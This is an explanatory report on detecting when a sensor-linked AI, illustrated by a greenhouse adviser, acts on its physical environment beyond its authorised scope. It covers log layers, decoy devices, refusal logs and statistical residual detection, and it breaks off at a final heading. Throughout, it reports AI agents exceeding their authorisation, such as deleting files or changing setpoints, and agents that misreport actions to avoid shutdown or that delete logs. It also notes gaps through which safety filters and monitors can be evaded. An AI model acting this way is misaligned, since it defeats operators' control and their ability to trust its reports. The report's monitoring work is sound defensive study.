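# Early warning signals that a sensor-linked AI system has begun acting on its physical or biological environment

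## What counts as an AI system acting on its environment beyond its scope?

A sensor-linked AI system receives measurements from the physical world, such as the temperature of a room or the pressure in a pipe. Greenhouses, factories, laboratories and clinics use such systems. Some only give people readings, forecasts and recommendations. A growing number can also send commands to an actuator, a device that turns a command into a physical change, such as a valve, heater, pump or robot joint. The system's scope is the set of actions and effects that the operator has authorised, explicitly or by clear implication. The system takes an out-of-scope physical action when it causes a physical or biological change outside that scope.

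Early warning matters because physical changes can be hard to undo. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that a researcher can restart a simulation from a saved state but may be unable to recover a spilled chemical or a contaminated sample. Yet most of the out-of-scope actions documented in 2026 were digital, so much of the evidence concerns files, emails and code, and applies only partly to heaters and valves.

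### Sensing, deciding and intervening

A thermostat illustrates most of the relevant terms. A sensor measures the room's temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called a setpoint, and chooses a command. The actuator, in this case a heater, carries out the command. The room warms, the sensor measures the new temperature, and the controller uses that measurement to choose its next command. This is a closed loop, because the system's outputs change what its sensors measure next. If the wire to the heater is cut, the loop is open, and the sensor keeps measuring but the controller's commands no longer affect the measurements.

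*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases a general account of control on this loop, which it divides into sensing, decision-making and intervention. People, organisations or machines can perform any of these functions. The paper defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If a climate computer sends a grower so many alerts that he overlooks the one about frost, he has lost control of his greenhouse even though the computer has not gained it. The loop can break at any of the three functions. A sensor may lag or miss detail, a decision-maker may freeze or stick to a choice that newer readings have made outdated, and an intervention may come too late or land in the wrong place.

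Chin and colleagues also divide a system's surroundings into the proximate environment, which the system is meant to act on, and the wider environment, which is everything else that can influence the system. For a thermostat, the room is the proximate environment and the weather outside is part of the wider one. The division depends on the system, so the same air can be in the proximate environment of one device and the wider environment of another in the same building.

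### An adviser in a greenhouse

An AI system in a greenhouse might read temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide but be allowed only to advise the grower. On the same network is a heater controller, a small computer that switches the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. The greenhouse air is the controller's proximate environment, but it is part of the AI's wider environment, because it affects the AI's readings while the AI is meant to influence only the grower's decision. When such a system exceeds its scope, it has begun to act on something that the operator had left in its wider environment.

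This greenhouse is fictional, but researchers have built similar ones. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a compact greenhouse with a 100-watt heater, fans, an irrigation valve and sensors for the same three quantities, among others, as a test platform for controllers based on language models. It also holds a live plant, whose slow responses add uncertainty to the climate. The simplest controller in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) is a single question to OpenAI's GPT-4o about how to set the heater and the fan, given the current, outside and target temperatures. The text of the answer would be the same whether it went to a person or straight to the equipment.

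We can distinguish four situations in this example. In the first, the AI only observes, storing the readings and drawing a graph without changing anything in the greenhouse. Observation can also involve action, since an AI that turns a camera to inspect a leaf has used an actuator. An AI may also read data it shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls this data overreach and distinguishes it from action overreach. For example, an assistant commits data overreach if it reads a user's bank activity to help budget a trip, and action overreach if it phones the airport when nobody requested a call. Reading the grower's private letters would also breach the AI's scope, but it wouldn't change the greenhouse.

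When the AI advises, it writes "lower the setpoint to 17 °C tonight" and the grower decides whether to do it. If he then permits the AI to choose setpoints between 16 and 20 °C, and it sends 17 to the heater controller, it is acting within its scope. If the AI had sent the same number while it was still an adviser, it would have acted beyond its scope.

The command, the heater's response and the temperature curve may be identical in these last two situations. They differ in what the grower has authorised, so a monitor needs a record of the system's scope as well as the air temperature. Sensors and a heater sharing a network are also not enough to show that the system is acting beyond its scope. *Physical AI* reserves its title term for systems that have a path for intervention, either directly or through commands to equipment, and that use feedback from the outcome in what they do next. The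 greenhouse network provides such a path, but the system's scope excludes using it.

### Hard cases at the boundary

If the grower follows every piece of advice, the loop is closed in practice. The AI recommends 17 °C, the grower enters 17, the air cools, and the AI bases its next recommendation on the cooler reading. Chin and colleagues allow a loop to run through people and machines together, so a grower who always follows the advice carries out the intervention but no longer decides on it. That alone does not put the AI out of scope, since he authorised it to advise and makes each change himself. But if the AI reports a humidity that the sensor never measured, and the grower opens the vents because of it, the resulting change falls outside his consent, which covered a response to the real reading. If instead the nursery's owner required human judgement on every change, and the grower enters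 the recommended settings without exercising any, the failure is one of supervision, and calling it an out-of-scope action by the AI would blur the term.

An AI can be given access by mistake without being authorised to use it. For example, an installer might place the AI's network account in a group that has write access to the heater controller. A heating command sent through that account is still out of scope. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on this distinction in a test of AI agents on software tasks. The test deliberately leaves the forbidden path open, on the ground that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. But if the grower confuses two menus and tells the AI that it may run the heating when he meant the lamps, he has authorised the heating, though unwisely. The AI then stays within scope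 until he corrects himself or the context makes his mistake clear.

An authorised command can have an unforeseen effect. If a greenhouse AI is allowed to choose night temperatures between 14 and 20 °C and picks 14 to save fuel, relative humidity rises because cooler air holds less water vapour. Water then condenses on the leaves, and mould may follow. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) associates excessive humidity with conditions that favour condensation and disease, although its greenhouse model does not include disease. A grower who allows a range of temperatures has clearly, if implicitly, accepted their ordinary consequences in the same air, so the mould is a sign of bad control within scope.

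Suppose the boiler also heats a seedling house next door. A permitted rise to 20 °C uses so much hot water that the seedlings get cold. The AI had the authority to send the command, but the command affected seedlings that the grower had never placed under the AI's control. Because scope covers effects as well as actions, this counts as an out-of-scope physical action. This classification is disputable, since the AI sent no forbidden command. But a monitor that checked only commands would miss the effect on the seedlings, which seems reason enough to keep effects in the definition.

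Refused commands are the remaining hard case. In the live runs of *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a language-model agent had write access to a physical plant through a safety layer that allowed it one setpoint per run. In one task it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. The agent knew this goal but not that it could change only a humidity setpoint, between 3 and 7%, and it learned these limits from the layer's refusals. Five refusals in a row ended a run. A refused command leaves the plant unchanged, so it is at most an attempt at out-of-scope action. In these runs it was not clearly even that, because the agent could find the boundary only by trying and failing. A monitor can therefore infer little from a count of refusals without knowing what the agent had been told.

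### Why neither harm nor intent is needed

Zhang and colleagues begin with a user who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists its suggestions and also archives several threads and deletes some messages itself. She loses nothing important, but the agent has still done something she did not ask it to do.

Their benchmark contains 286 tasks that the researchers derived from 44 documented cases. Each task has a contract that states the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that are not authorised. The researchers judge completion and breach separately, so an agent can complete a task and still fail. Across 6,864 runs with four models and three harnesses (the software around a model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and keeps the logs), agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was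 17.9% where the forbidden action led directly to harm and 20.8% where it did not. A test that scored only harm would have counted the harmless breaches as safe. Because these were software tasks, the percentages do not estimate how likely an AI is to adjust a heater without authorisation, but the distinction between breach and harm still applies to physical systems.

An unrequested 17 °C setpoint in a greenhouse is worth flagging even if the tomatoes thrive on it. Whether such a change helps or kills the plants depends largely on the weather and the crop, but the AI reaches the heater by the same path either way, and a harmless change may be the first visible sign that this path exists. Alarms about harmless changes do take attention that the grower needs for real trouble. An official reporting threshold can sensibly be higher, as in the US guidance of October 2026, which reserves "control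 incident" for significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits or oversight. However, a monitor that waits for significant action gives up some of its warning time.

Intent drops out for a different reason: the definition works without it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents ordinary requests with no attacker involved, such as tidying a folder, and found agents that also deleted the only copy of a set of passwords and keys. They define an overeager action, op, as follows:

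Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ ∨ ΔΣ_read ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)

A is the set of actions the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Σ is the state of the environment, such as files, running processes and network connections. ΔΣ_write is what the action changes in that state, ΔΣ_read is what it reads, and R_sensitive is a list of places declared sensitive in advance. An action is therefore overeager if it is unauthorised and either changes the state or reads from a sensitive place. The definition has no term for motive, and Qu and colleagues expressly exclude intentions that never lead to an action.

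The formula needs two alterations before it fits a greenhouse. Reading a file warms no air, so the second branch can go. And the chilled seedlings show that an authorised action may have an unauthorised effect, which a test of the action alone cannot catch. Write ΔΣ_phys for the physical changes that the action causes and E for the changes that the operator has authorised. Then:

Out-of-scope(op) ≡ ΔΣ_phys ≠ ∅ ∧ (op ∉ A ∨ ΔΣ_phys ⊄ E)

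This version depends heavily on the word "causes", since a sunny morning also warms the air, and proving cause is a separate problem.

Both A and E depend on what the operator has left unsaid. Qu and colleagues ran paired scenarios with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user consented to. The overeager rate was 0.0% with the statement and 17.1% without it. They treat the zero partly as an artefact, because an agent that can check its actions against a written list no longer has to infer its limits. If the result carries over from coding to climate control, the words "you may only advise" belong in a grower's instructions.

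### Six routes from sensing to physical effect

An AI that reads a thermometer can come to change the temperature in several ways, some without the AI sending a command to a machine. Safety engineers have a method for locating the weak part in each. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) explains accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis based on it.

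The analyst first draws a control structure. A controller issues control actions through an actuator to a controlled process, and a sensor returns feedback. The controller has a control algorithm, which selects actions, and a process model, which represents how the process works. A control action can be unsafe if it is missing when needed, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. A sound action can also fail to reach the process as intended.

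Barrett and colleagues analyse a structure in which the controller is human and the AI is part of the controlled process. Applied to the greenhouse, this structure gives two nested control loops. In the inner loop, the heater controller holds the air temperature. In the outer loop, the grower keeps the whole installation, including the AI, within bounds, with instructions, permissions and the off switch as actuators and the displays and logs as sensors. An out-of-scope action is a failure of the outer loop, even if the inner loop holds the temperature to within a tenth of a degree of its setpoint.

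An AI system acts beyond its scope most directly when it misuses write access that the operator granted for another purpose. The grower lets the AI write to the heater controller to prevent frost, and on a mild afternoon the AI uses that access to raise the temperature and make the plants flower earlier. The failure is in the controlled process, where one component does something the grower did not intend. Barrett and colleagues describe versions of this in which an AI optimises only some of the intended goals or ranks them differently from its designer. The grower's control algorithm is also at fault if he granted access without limits. The safety layer in *Narrow and Deep* imposes such limits from outside the agent.

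A new tool or permission can allow an AI that only gave advice to start acting without the grower realizing it. Suppose the supplier's update adds a connector for building equipment and switches it on by default. In their table of causes, Barrett and colleagues treat granting access as a control action in its own right, unsafe when it leads to a hazard. They trace the error to the controller's process model, which in this case is the grower's belief that the AI still only advises. Chin and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will in fact do in operation. The update raises the AI's intrinsic variety on the day it is installed, but its effective variety may not change until weeks later, on the first night when the connector happens to be useful.

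A setting can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the AI has permission to raise the minimum temperature to 15 °C for one frosty night, and nobody restores the old value in the morning. The heater controller will keep the 15 °C minimum for weeks, even if the grower has switched the AI off. In mild weather the stored value has no effect, so the air temperature may not change until long after the setting did. Under STPA, this counts as a command that lasted too long. In the outer loop, the sensor fails because no display compares the stored value with the agreed one. In the trials of *Narrow and Deep*, the program that supervised the agent prevented this by restoring the baseline setpoint after each run.

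An AI without an actuator can still affect its environment through people who act on its output. Suppose a greenhouse AI is allowed to advise the grower, but it messages the night worker instead. If he takes the message for an order and opens the roof vents in a frost, the air cools just as it would if the AI had opened them. The fault is in the worker's process model, which credits the AI with more competence or authority than it has. Strictly, this case goes beyond the structure that Barrett and colleagues analyse, since they leave out human controllers who work with AI assistance.

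Their worked example nevertheless shows how to include such a case. In it, a fictional intelligence agency uses an AI to read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. The AI can only flag messages, but the loss at stake is an explosion in a crowded place. The example puts the human officer who receives the flags inside the controlled process and has separate overseers sample both flagged and unflagged chats. A nursery could copy this arrangement if a night worker followed the AI's advice and a manager checked it. A grower who does both jobs cannot, because he is part of the process he supervises and his feedback is not independent of it.

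Predictions can also alter what they predict. Suppose the AI forecasts a humid night and the grower turns up the heating to dry the air. The night stays dry, so the forecast looks wrong in the record. If the supplier retrains the model on that record, later forecasts shift, the grower's heating shifts with them, and over a season the climate may drift to conditions nobody chose. Chin and colleagues compare loops of this kind to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, and argue that a decision-maker has to allow for how its surroundings react to it. The humidity sensor works correctly here. The fault is again in a process model, which leaves out the forecast's effect on the night's humidity. Whether the drift counts as out of scope is arguable, because the grower chose each night's heating and had the authority to do so. One reason to count it is that he authorised only forecasts, not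 a change in the climate.

An AI system can also affect its environment through other software or agents. An energy-saving program on the greenhouse network might read the AI's forecast from a shared database and adjust the heating accordingly. Or the AI might ask a maintenance agent, which has write access, to change the setpoint. The heater controller then logs a command from an approved sender. Barrett and colleagues exclude effects between systems, including second controllers that act on the same process and inputs from other AI systems, so their table has no row for this. Extending the table would add one weakness in the grower's process model, which lacks the link between the two programs, and another at the actuator, which checks who sent a command but not where the request originated.

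These routes can also combine over time. An update opens the connector in March, the AI raises a stored minimum in May, and the heating first responds to it in October. Barrett and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that control systems tend to decay in this way before they fail, as people grow complacent and their understanding of the process goes out of date. Several weaknesses may coexist until one event triggers them. Audits and rules for managing changes can catch them before then. In this greenhouse, a check of the AI's permissions in April would have found the connector six months before the air grew warm.

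## Which signals appear in the AI system's own records?

The April check that would have found the greenhouse's connector needs a record of what the AI can reach. Other checks need records of what the AI has tried and done. These records come from several points between the AI and the heater, and each lacks something that another contains. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), the US guidance of October 2026 lists four places to monitor: the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. A physical system adds a fifth, the device that receives the command.

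### From the model to the heater

Suppose the greenhouse AI, which may only advise, raises the heater's setpoint from 16 to 20 °C at two in the morning. The earliest trace may be in its reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, which many current models write before they answer or act. The system could write "the heater is on this network, so I can raise it myself" seconds before it sends the command. OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, from March 2026, describes how the company uses such text to watch its own coding agents. Reasoning text from 2026 models can reveal a plan before any other record does, so a stated plan is worth checking. But the text is not a complete or dependable account of what a model will do, and the absence of a stated plan does not rule one out.

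The harness logs each tool call with its time, its values and the reply, so its log is the best record of what the AI asked for. In this case, it would show a call to the heater tool with the value 20. The log may contain little about what the tool then did. If the AI starts a script, the harness may log one line while the script opens files, launches programs and contacts other devices. *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig found about seven processes at the core of the operating system for every action an agent writes in its log. This early figure comes from a vendor with a product to sell and is based on office and cloud computers.

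The host is the computer that runs the harness. Its operating system can record which programs start, which files change and which connections open, so its records can reveal a script that reaches the heater without a tool call. The records don't include the grower's instructions, so if they show that a program changed a file, someone still has to find out whether the task required the change.

A network monitor would detect the host contacting the heater controller at two o'clock. If it can decode the control protocol, it can also distinguish a write command from a request for a reading. But a security team may see the traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A network monitor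 would also miss any action that stays inside one computer.

The heater controller can log the command, the sender's account, and the old and new setpoints. A security company's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the four-layer list neglects the accounts and access keys an agent acts through, and recommends keeping the receiving system's log where the agent can't reach it. This log matters most for physical action because it is the last record before the heater responds. A cheap controller may not keep a log, so the grower would need a separate program that reads the controller's settings every few minutes and stores them elsewhere.

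Even a good device log can mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes a fictional purchasing agent with broad access to finance and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. Every entry in the audit logs carries the trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect. The heater controller has the same weakness, because when an energy-saving program passes on a request from the AI, the controller's log names the program instead of the AI.

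### What to look for

The clearest signal is a first write command from a system that has only ever read. Monitors usually need a baseline of normal behaviour to judge new events against. In a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, described by Help Net Security, nearly half of the security professionals said their organisations were not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. An AI that only advises a greenhouse grower is easier to monitor than most because it normally sends no write commands, so a simple rule can flag the first one. Once the grower lets the AI choose setpoints, that rule is useless, and the monitor needs a list of permitted devices and ranges. It can then catch a command to a device outside the task, such as an irrigation valve when the AI may only set the heater.

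A changed limit or configuration file can give earlier warning than a command. If the AI raises the highest permitted setpoint from 20 to 26 °C in May, the air temperature may not change until autumn, but a monitor can find the change the same day by comparing the file with an approved copy. A new credential (a password, key or token that lets a program use a service) can also give early warning, because a key to the heater controller expands what the AI can do even before the AI uses it.

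New network destinations are easiest to spot when the operator has listed the permitted ones. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), recommends a strict list and a monitored gateway. With both in place, the gateway logs a refused connection when the system tries to reach an unlisted server.

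An AI with access to email or a web shop could also order something from an outside supplier, such as a stronger heater or a technician's visit. A heater order wouldn't affect the greenhouse until the heater was delivered, so staff may have days to cancel it. The order would appear in the outgoing mail or the purchasing account, which monitoring of the heating equipment wouldn't cover. A message telling the night worker to open the vents would also appear in the outgoing mail, but staff might have only minutes to intervene.

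Most such signs will have an ordinary cause. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the data company Snowflake reports that it reviewed 610 sessions its own detector had flagged among its internal AI agents. It confirmed 21 as real detections and 561 as authorised work. Of the other 28, two were candidates and 26 needed more context.

Snowflake's detector mainly targeted people misusing agents, so the proportions may differ for agents that exceed their scope unprompted. Still, each signal should be listed with a possible innocent explanation.

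| Signal | Route it may point to | Where it shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First write command from a read-only system | New tool or permission | Harness, receiving device | An engineer is testing a planned upgrade |
| Command to a device outside the task | Misuse of write access | Harness, receiving device | The device list is out of date |
| Repeated refused commands | Misuse of write access; new tool or permission | Filter or safety layer | Nobody told the AI its limits |
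| Changed limit or configuration file | Setting that outlasts its reason | Host, receiving device | Staff adjusted it for the season |
| New credential or network destination | New tool or permission; other software or agents | Host, network | A key came up for renewal, or a supplier moved its server |
| Order with an outside supplier | People who act on the AI's output | Outgoing mail, purchasing account | The grower set up a standing order |
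| Stated plan in the reasoning text | Any route that begins with a choice by the AI | Model | The AI considers an option and drops it |
| Forecasts and the grower's settings drift together | Predictions that alter what they predict | Forecast archive, heater controller | The season or the crop has changed |

The last row was added because a forecast can change the climate through the grower's reactions without producing any of the other signals. The AI sends only forecasts, as it should, and the drift appears only when someone compares months of forecasts with the heating settings.

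### Refused commands

A refused command can give a warning before any thermometer does, because the log shows what the AI tried to do even though the plant is unchanged. Refusals are less informative when the safety layer also often refuses ordinary work. In *Narrow and Deep*, refusals were routine because the agent had to learn its limits from them. A filter for a physics experiment is a contrasting case.

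*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. The apparatus holds charged atoms in place and manipulates them with lasers. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own code for ARTIQ, a control system that times operations to the nanosecond. Faulty code could damage the equipment, so the researchers put a filter between the agent and the hardware.

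The agent can connect only to the filter, which forwards a call only with an authorisation token for that call's exact contents. For a script the agent has written, the filter can issue the token itself after two checks. It first searches the code for forbidden constructs, such as calls to the host's operating system. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate machine, which lists every operation the script would perform on the hardware. The filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the operator's limits for that device, and blocks the script if any value exceeds its limit. If the simulation result is unclear, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person. Sensitive operations always need a token from a human operator. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no deletions, records every call and decision.

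Such a log lets a monitor judge how serious each refusal is, as well as count them. The operator's configuration forbids the agent to use the valve that admits oxygen to the vacuum chamber, and any script that operates the valve fails the review. A script that tried to operate it would deserve more attention than one that set the laser slightly over its limit.

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own filter, on a second system at the University of Maryland with live control hardware but no feedback from trapped ions. They used 1,932 scripts, each with a predicted outcome, and about 250 tests of internal interfaces. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including values that built up over repeated loops. None of the tests succeeded in reusing a single-use token or in forging or erasing the audit record. The filter also approved all 631 scripts in a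 control set of realistic calibration code.

If everyday code resembles that control set, the filter will seldom refuse legitimate code, so a refusal is worth investigating. Even if that set were a random sample, zero refusals in 631 would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about one in 200. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run that would show how often suspicious code appears in normal operation. They designed the log to reconstruct events afterwards, so an operator who wants early warning has to add an alarm.

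An AI's actions after a refused request are often more informative than the refusal. An AI that requests 21 °C, is refused because the limit is 20 °C, and then stays below the limit has adapted to it. If it instead edits the file that stores the limit, or asks the energy-saving program for more heat, it is trying to get the same effect another way.

The filter guarantees only that no script drives a declared device past the operator's limit. It doesn't check whether the limit is right or the experiment sensible. A programmer can rewrite a forbidden operation in a form that the code search misses, and the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the real devices. A separate tool that scans submitted files can also run the agent's code before any review. An action that gets past the checks in one of these ways isn't logged as a refusal, so an empty refusal log doesn't show that the AI stayed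 within its scope.

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how their filter handles devices that the operator hasn't declared. When they describe the architecture, they write that the filter blocks a script that calls such a device and refers it to a person, but when they list the filter's limits, they write that undeclared channels pass. Anyone who copies the design should test whether the filter blocks these scripts.

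Another gap is that the simulator follows only one path when a script's next step depends on a measurement. Its model of the light detector always returns a count of zero, so the review doesn't cover what the script would do at a higher count. The code search rejects scripts of this kind when it recognises them. This hardly limited the researchers, because their calibration scripts fix every operation in advance. The gap would matter more in a greenhouse than in the ion trap, because climate control consists largely of rules such as "if humidity exceeds 85%, open the vents". A filter that always simulated 50% humidity would never simulate opening the vents, and one that rejected all such rules would leave the AI little to do.

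### A decoy vent

A canary is a decoy resource that no authorised task needs, so any contact with it raises an alarm. The October practices suggest placing canaries to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Suppose the grower adds a dummy actuator to the greenhouse network, a small computer that responds like a roof vent controller but has no motor. It is named "vent 4", though the greenhouse has only three real vents and no task mentions a fourth. If the AI sends vent 4 a command to open, the grower learns when the command was sent and from which account, and no cold air comes in. A write command should trigger a more serious alarm than a query, because a maintenance program that lists every device on the network will query the decoy too.

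The evidence for canaries comes from digital systems. Tracebit, a company that sells them, ran an AI attack framework called ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes, according to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. But an attack framework searches for things to break into, while a greenhouse adviser that oversteps once may go straight to the real heater without touching a canary.

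The dummy vent would not trigger an alert if the AI misused a heater it is allowed to control, if an old setting remained in effect, or if the night worker acted on a bad message. It is most useful when an update has given the AI access to more devices and the AI begins to try them out.

### What NIST found about monitoring in use

Operators who want to combine these records will find little settled guidance. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report that the US standards institute NIST published in March as AI 800-4, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They focus on generative AI, though they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds. They divide monitoring into six categories:

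- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors, including transparency and the quality of outputs
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people

No category is devoted to physical effects. An unauthorised heater command could count as a failure of functionality, security or compliance. If a company assigns these to separate teams, each team might leave it to the others.

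Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues list are worse for equipment than for software. One is that logs are fragmented across distributed infrastructure. In a greenhouse, the harness may run in a supplier's data centre while the heater controller sits in the boiler room with a clock that is four minutes slow, so the combined logs can show the heater responding before the command was sent. Workshop participants also asked for performance baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review. Drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance, is hard to detect even in software, and it is harder to detect in a greenhouse because the readings also change with the seasons.

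One participant asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks. A factory may have good reasons to isolate its control equipment, but a cloud monitoring service then receives no data from it. Another participant found it unclear what should happen after a monitor detects an anomaly. Stopping the agent is often a safe first response for software, but cutting off a greenhouse AI that also runs the heating could kill the plants on a frosty night, so the grower needs a fallback controller before adding an alarm.

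Participants also thought that operators make too little use of telemetry, data collected remotely from sensors and other sources. They were thinking of patterns of use, but the same data could help check an AI's commands against their effects. According to the news site MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine how its guidance on logs should change for AI incidents, but its road map has no deadlines.

### Missing records and unreliable accounts

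Records cover only the channels that someone has instrumented. In the ion-trap laboratory, the oven that supplies atoms to the trap has a power supply controlled over a separate serial link. Wang and colleagues sensibly gave the agent no interface to the oven. But the oven appears in no simulation trace, so if an agent found a way to control it, the filter could not block the agent's actions. A greenhouse has similar channels, such as a telephone call to the night worker or a heater with its own remote-control app. An operator can list every actuator and identify which record would show a change to it. Any actuator with no such record needs a sensor or a lock.

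Records also expire, and TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping audit logs. In the earlier case of the connector, the entries from March and May would have been deleted by October, when the air grew warm. A year is a more sensible minimum for equipment used seasonally.

An AI with enough access can delete records. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent's permissions already allow the deletion, so the insider doesn't have to deceive it or bypass its permissions.

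The same guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. An honest agent can also be wrong about what it did. For instance, it may assume that a command failed because it timed out, when the heater had accepted the new value. The agent's reports therefore need to be checked. If the AI reports that it changed nothing overnight, the grower can compare the report with the setpoints in the heater controller's log. This comparison is worth little if the AI has write access to the folder where the controller keeps that log.

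## Which signals appear in physical measurements?

An AI that alters a log doesn't change how much power a heater used or how much heat it gave off, and a monitor can measure both without relying on the AI's records. Engineers first used such measurements to find faulty equipment. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) applies the same techniques to attacks on cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which computers control physical equipment. Most of the later research also concerns people who attack factories and waterworks. This research provides evidence from physical systems, but an AI that exceeds its scope may behave differently from someone trying to damage equipment.

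### Comparing each reading with a prediction

The monitor needs a model that predicts each reading from known causes. In a greenhouse, these include the outdoor temperature, the sunlight and the heating. The residual r(t) is the difference between the measured value y(t) and the predicted value ŷ(t):

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

If a model predicts an air temperature of 16.0 °C and the thermometer shows 16.5 °C, the residual (measured minus predicted) is 0.5 °C. In normal operation the residuals scatter around zero, because thermometers are noisy and models are imperfect. A lasting shift away from zero suggests that something missing from the model is affecting the air or the thermometer.

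The monitor's ability to detect a change depends on which causes its model includes. If the AI raises the heater's setpoint from 16 to 16.5 °C without authorisation, a model that receives the heater's actual power use will predict the extra warmth, so the residual will stay near zero. A model that receives the setpoint the grower agreed to will predict 16 °C, leaving a residual of 0.5 °C. To detect out-of-scope action, the monitor should therefore predict from authorised causes. A second model based on actual power use can still help identify another source of heat, or an open vent, or a faulty thermometer.

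The model should also continue from its own earlier predictions. If it restarts from each new reading, its next prediction will already include most of the extra half-degree, so the residual shrinks even though the greenhouse is still too warm.

### Adding up small differences

Suppose the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and the monitor takes a reading every five minutes. A single reading half a degree too warm proves little, because noise alone produces one nearly twice a day. Several in a row are much less likely to be chance. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals:

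S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

The sum S starts at zero. For each reading, the rule adds the residual and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which uses this form of the rule, explains that the allowance stops the sum from growing steadily when nothing is wrong. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a cool week doesn't cancel out a later warming. This sum detects only warming, so the grower needs a second sum, with the sign of the residual reversed, to detect cooling.

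With k = 0.25 °C and h = 1.0 °C, the sum grows by about 0.25 per reading after the AI raises the setpoint and the air has settled at 16.5 °C, because the residual then averages 0.5. If the first five residuals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the successive sums are 0.15, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90 and 1.45, and the alarm comes at the fifth reading, when the sum exceeds h. On average, the alarm takes between four and five readings.

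Testing each reading separately would be much slower. To keep false alarms equally rare, the alarm threshold would have to be a residual of about 0.97 °C, and detecting the same half-degree shift would then take about 100 readings.

According to the statistical software company SAS, designers choose k and h by looking at the average run length, which is the expected number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. For the greenhouse, a standard approximation gives the following average run lengths, if the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next.

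| Steady shift | k = 0.25, h = 1.0 | k = 0.1, h = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 1.5 million readings (14 years) | 140,000 readings (16 months) |
| 0.1 °C | 9,000 readings (1 month) | 125 readings (10 hours) |
| 0.2 °C | 140 readings (12 hours) | 20 readings (100 minutes) |
| 0.5 °C | 4 to 5 readings (about 25 minutes) | 5 to 6 readings (about 30 minutes) |

With k at 0.25, the alarm misses most steady shifts below 0.25 °C. A shift of 0.1 °C adds an average of 0.1 to the sum at each reading, but k subtracts 0.25, so the sum keeps falling back to zero and only an unusual run of noise can trigger the alarm. For shifts just below 0.25 °C, such runs are common enough that the alarm usually comes within a day. The second setting catches smaller shifts and is only slightly slower to detect a shift of 0.5 °C, but it gives false alarms about ten times as often.

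Small shifts matter more when the physical system is already close to danger. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) proposes a warning for attacks that evade ordinary detectors. It estimates whether such an attack could succeed from the system's current state and how close the system is to unsafe conditions. In simulations, the warning came well before the attack could cause damage. By the same reasoning, an unexplained cooling of 0.2 °C deserves more attention when the seedlings are already near the lowest temperature they can survive.

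### When normal operation changes

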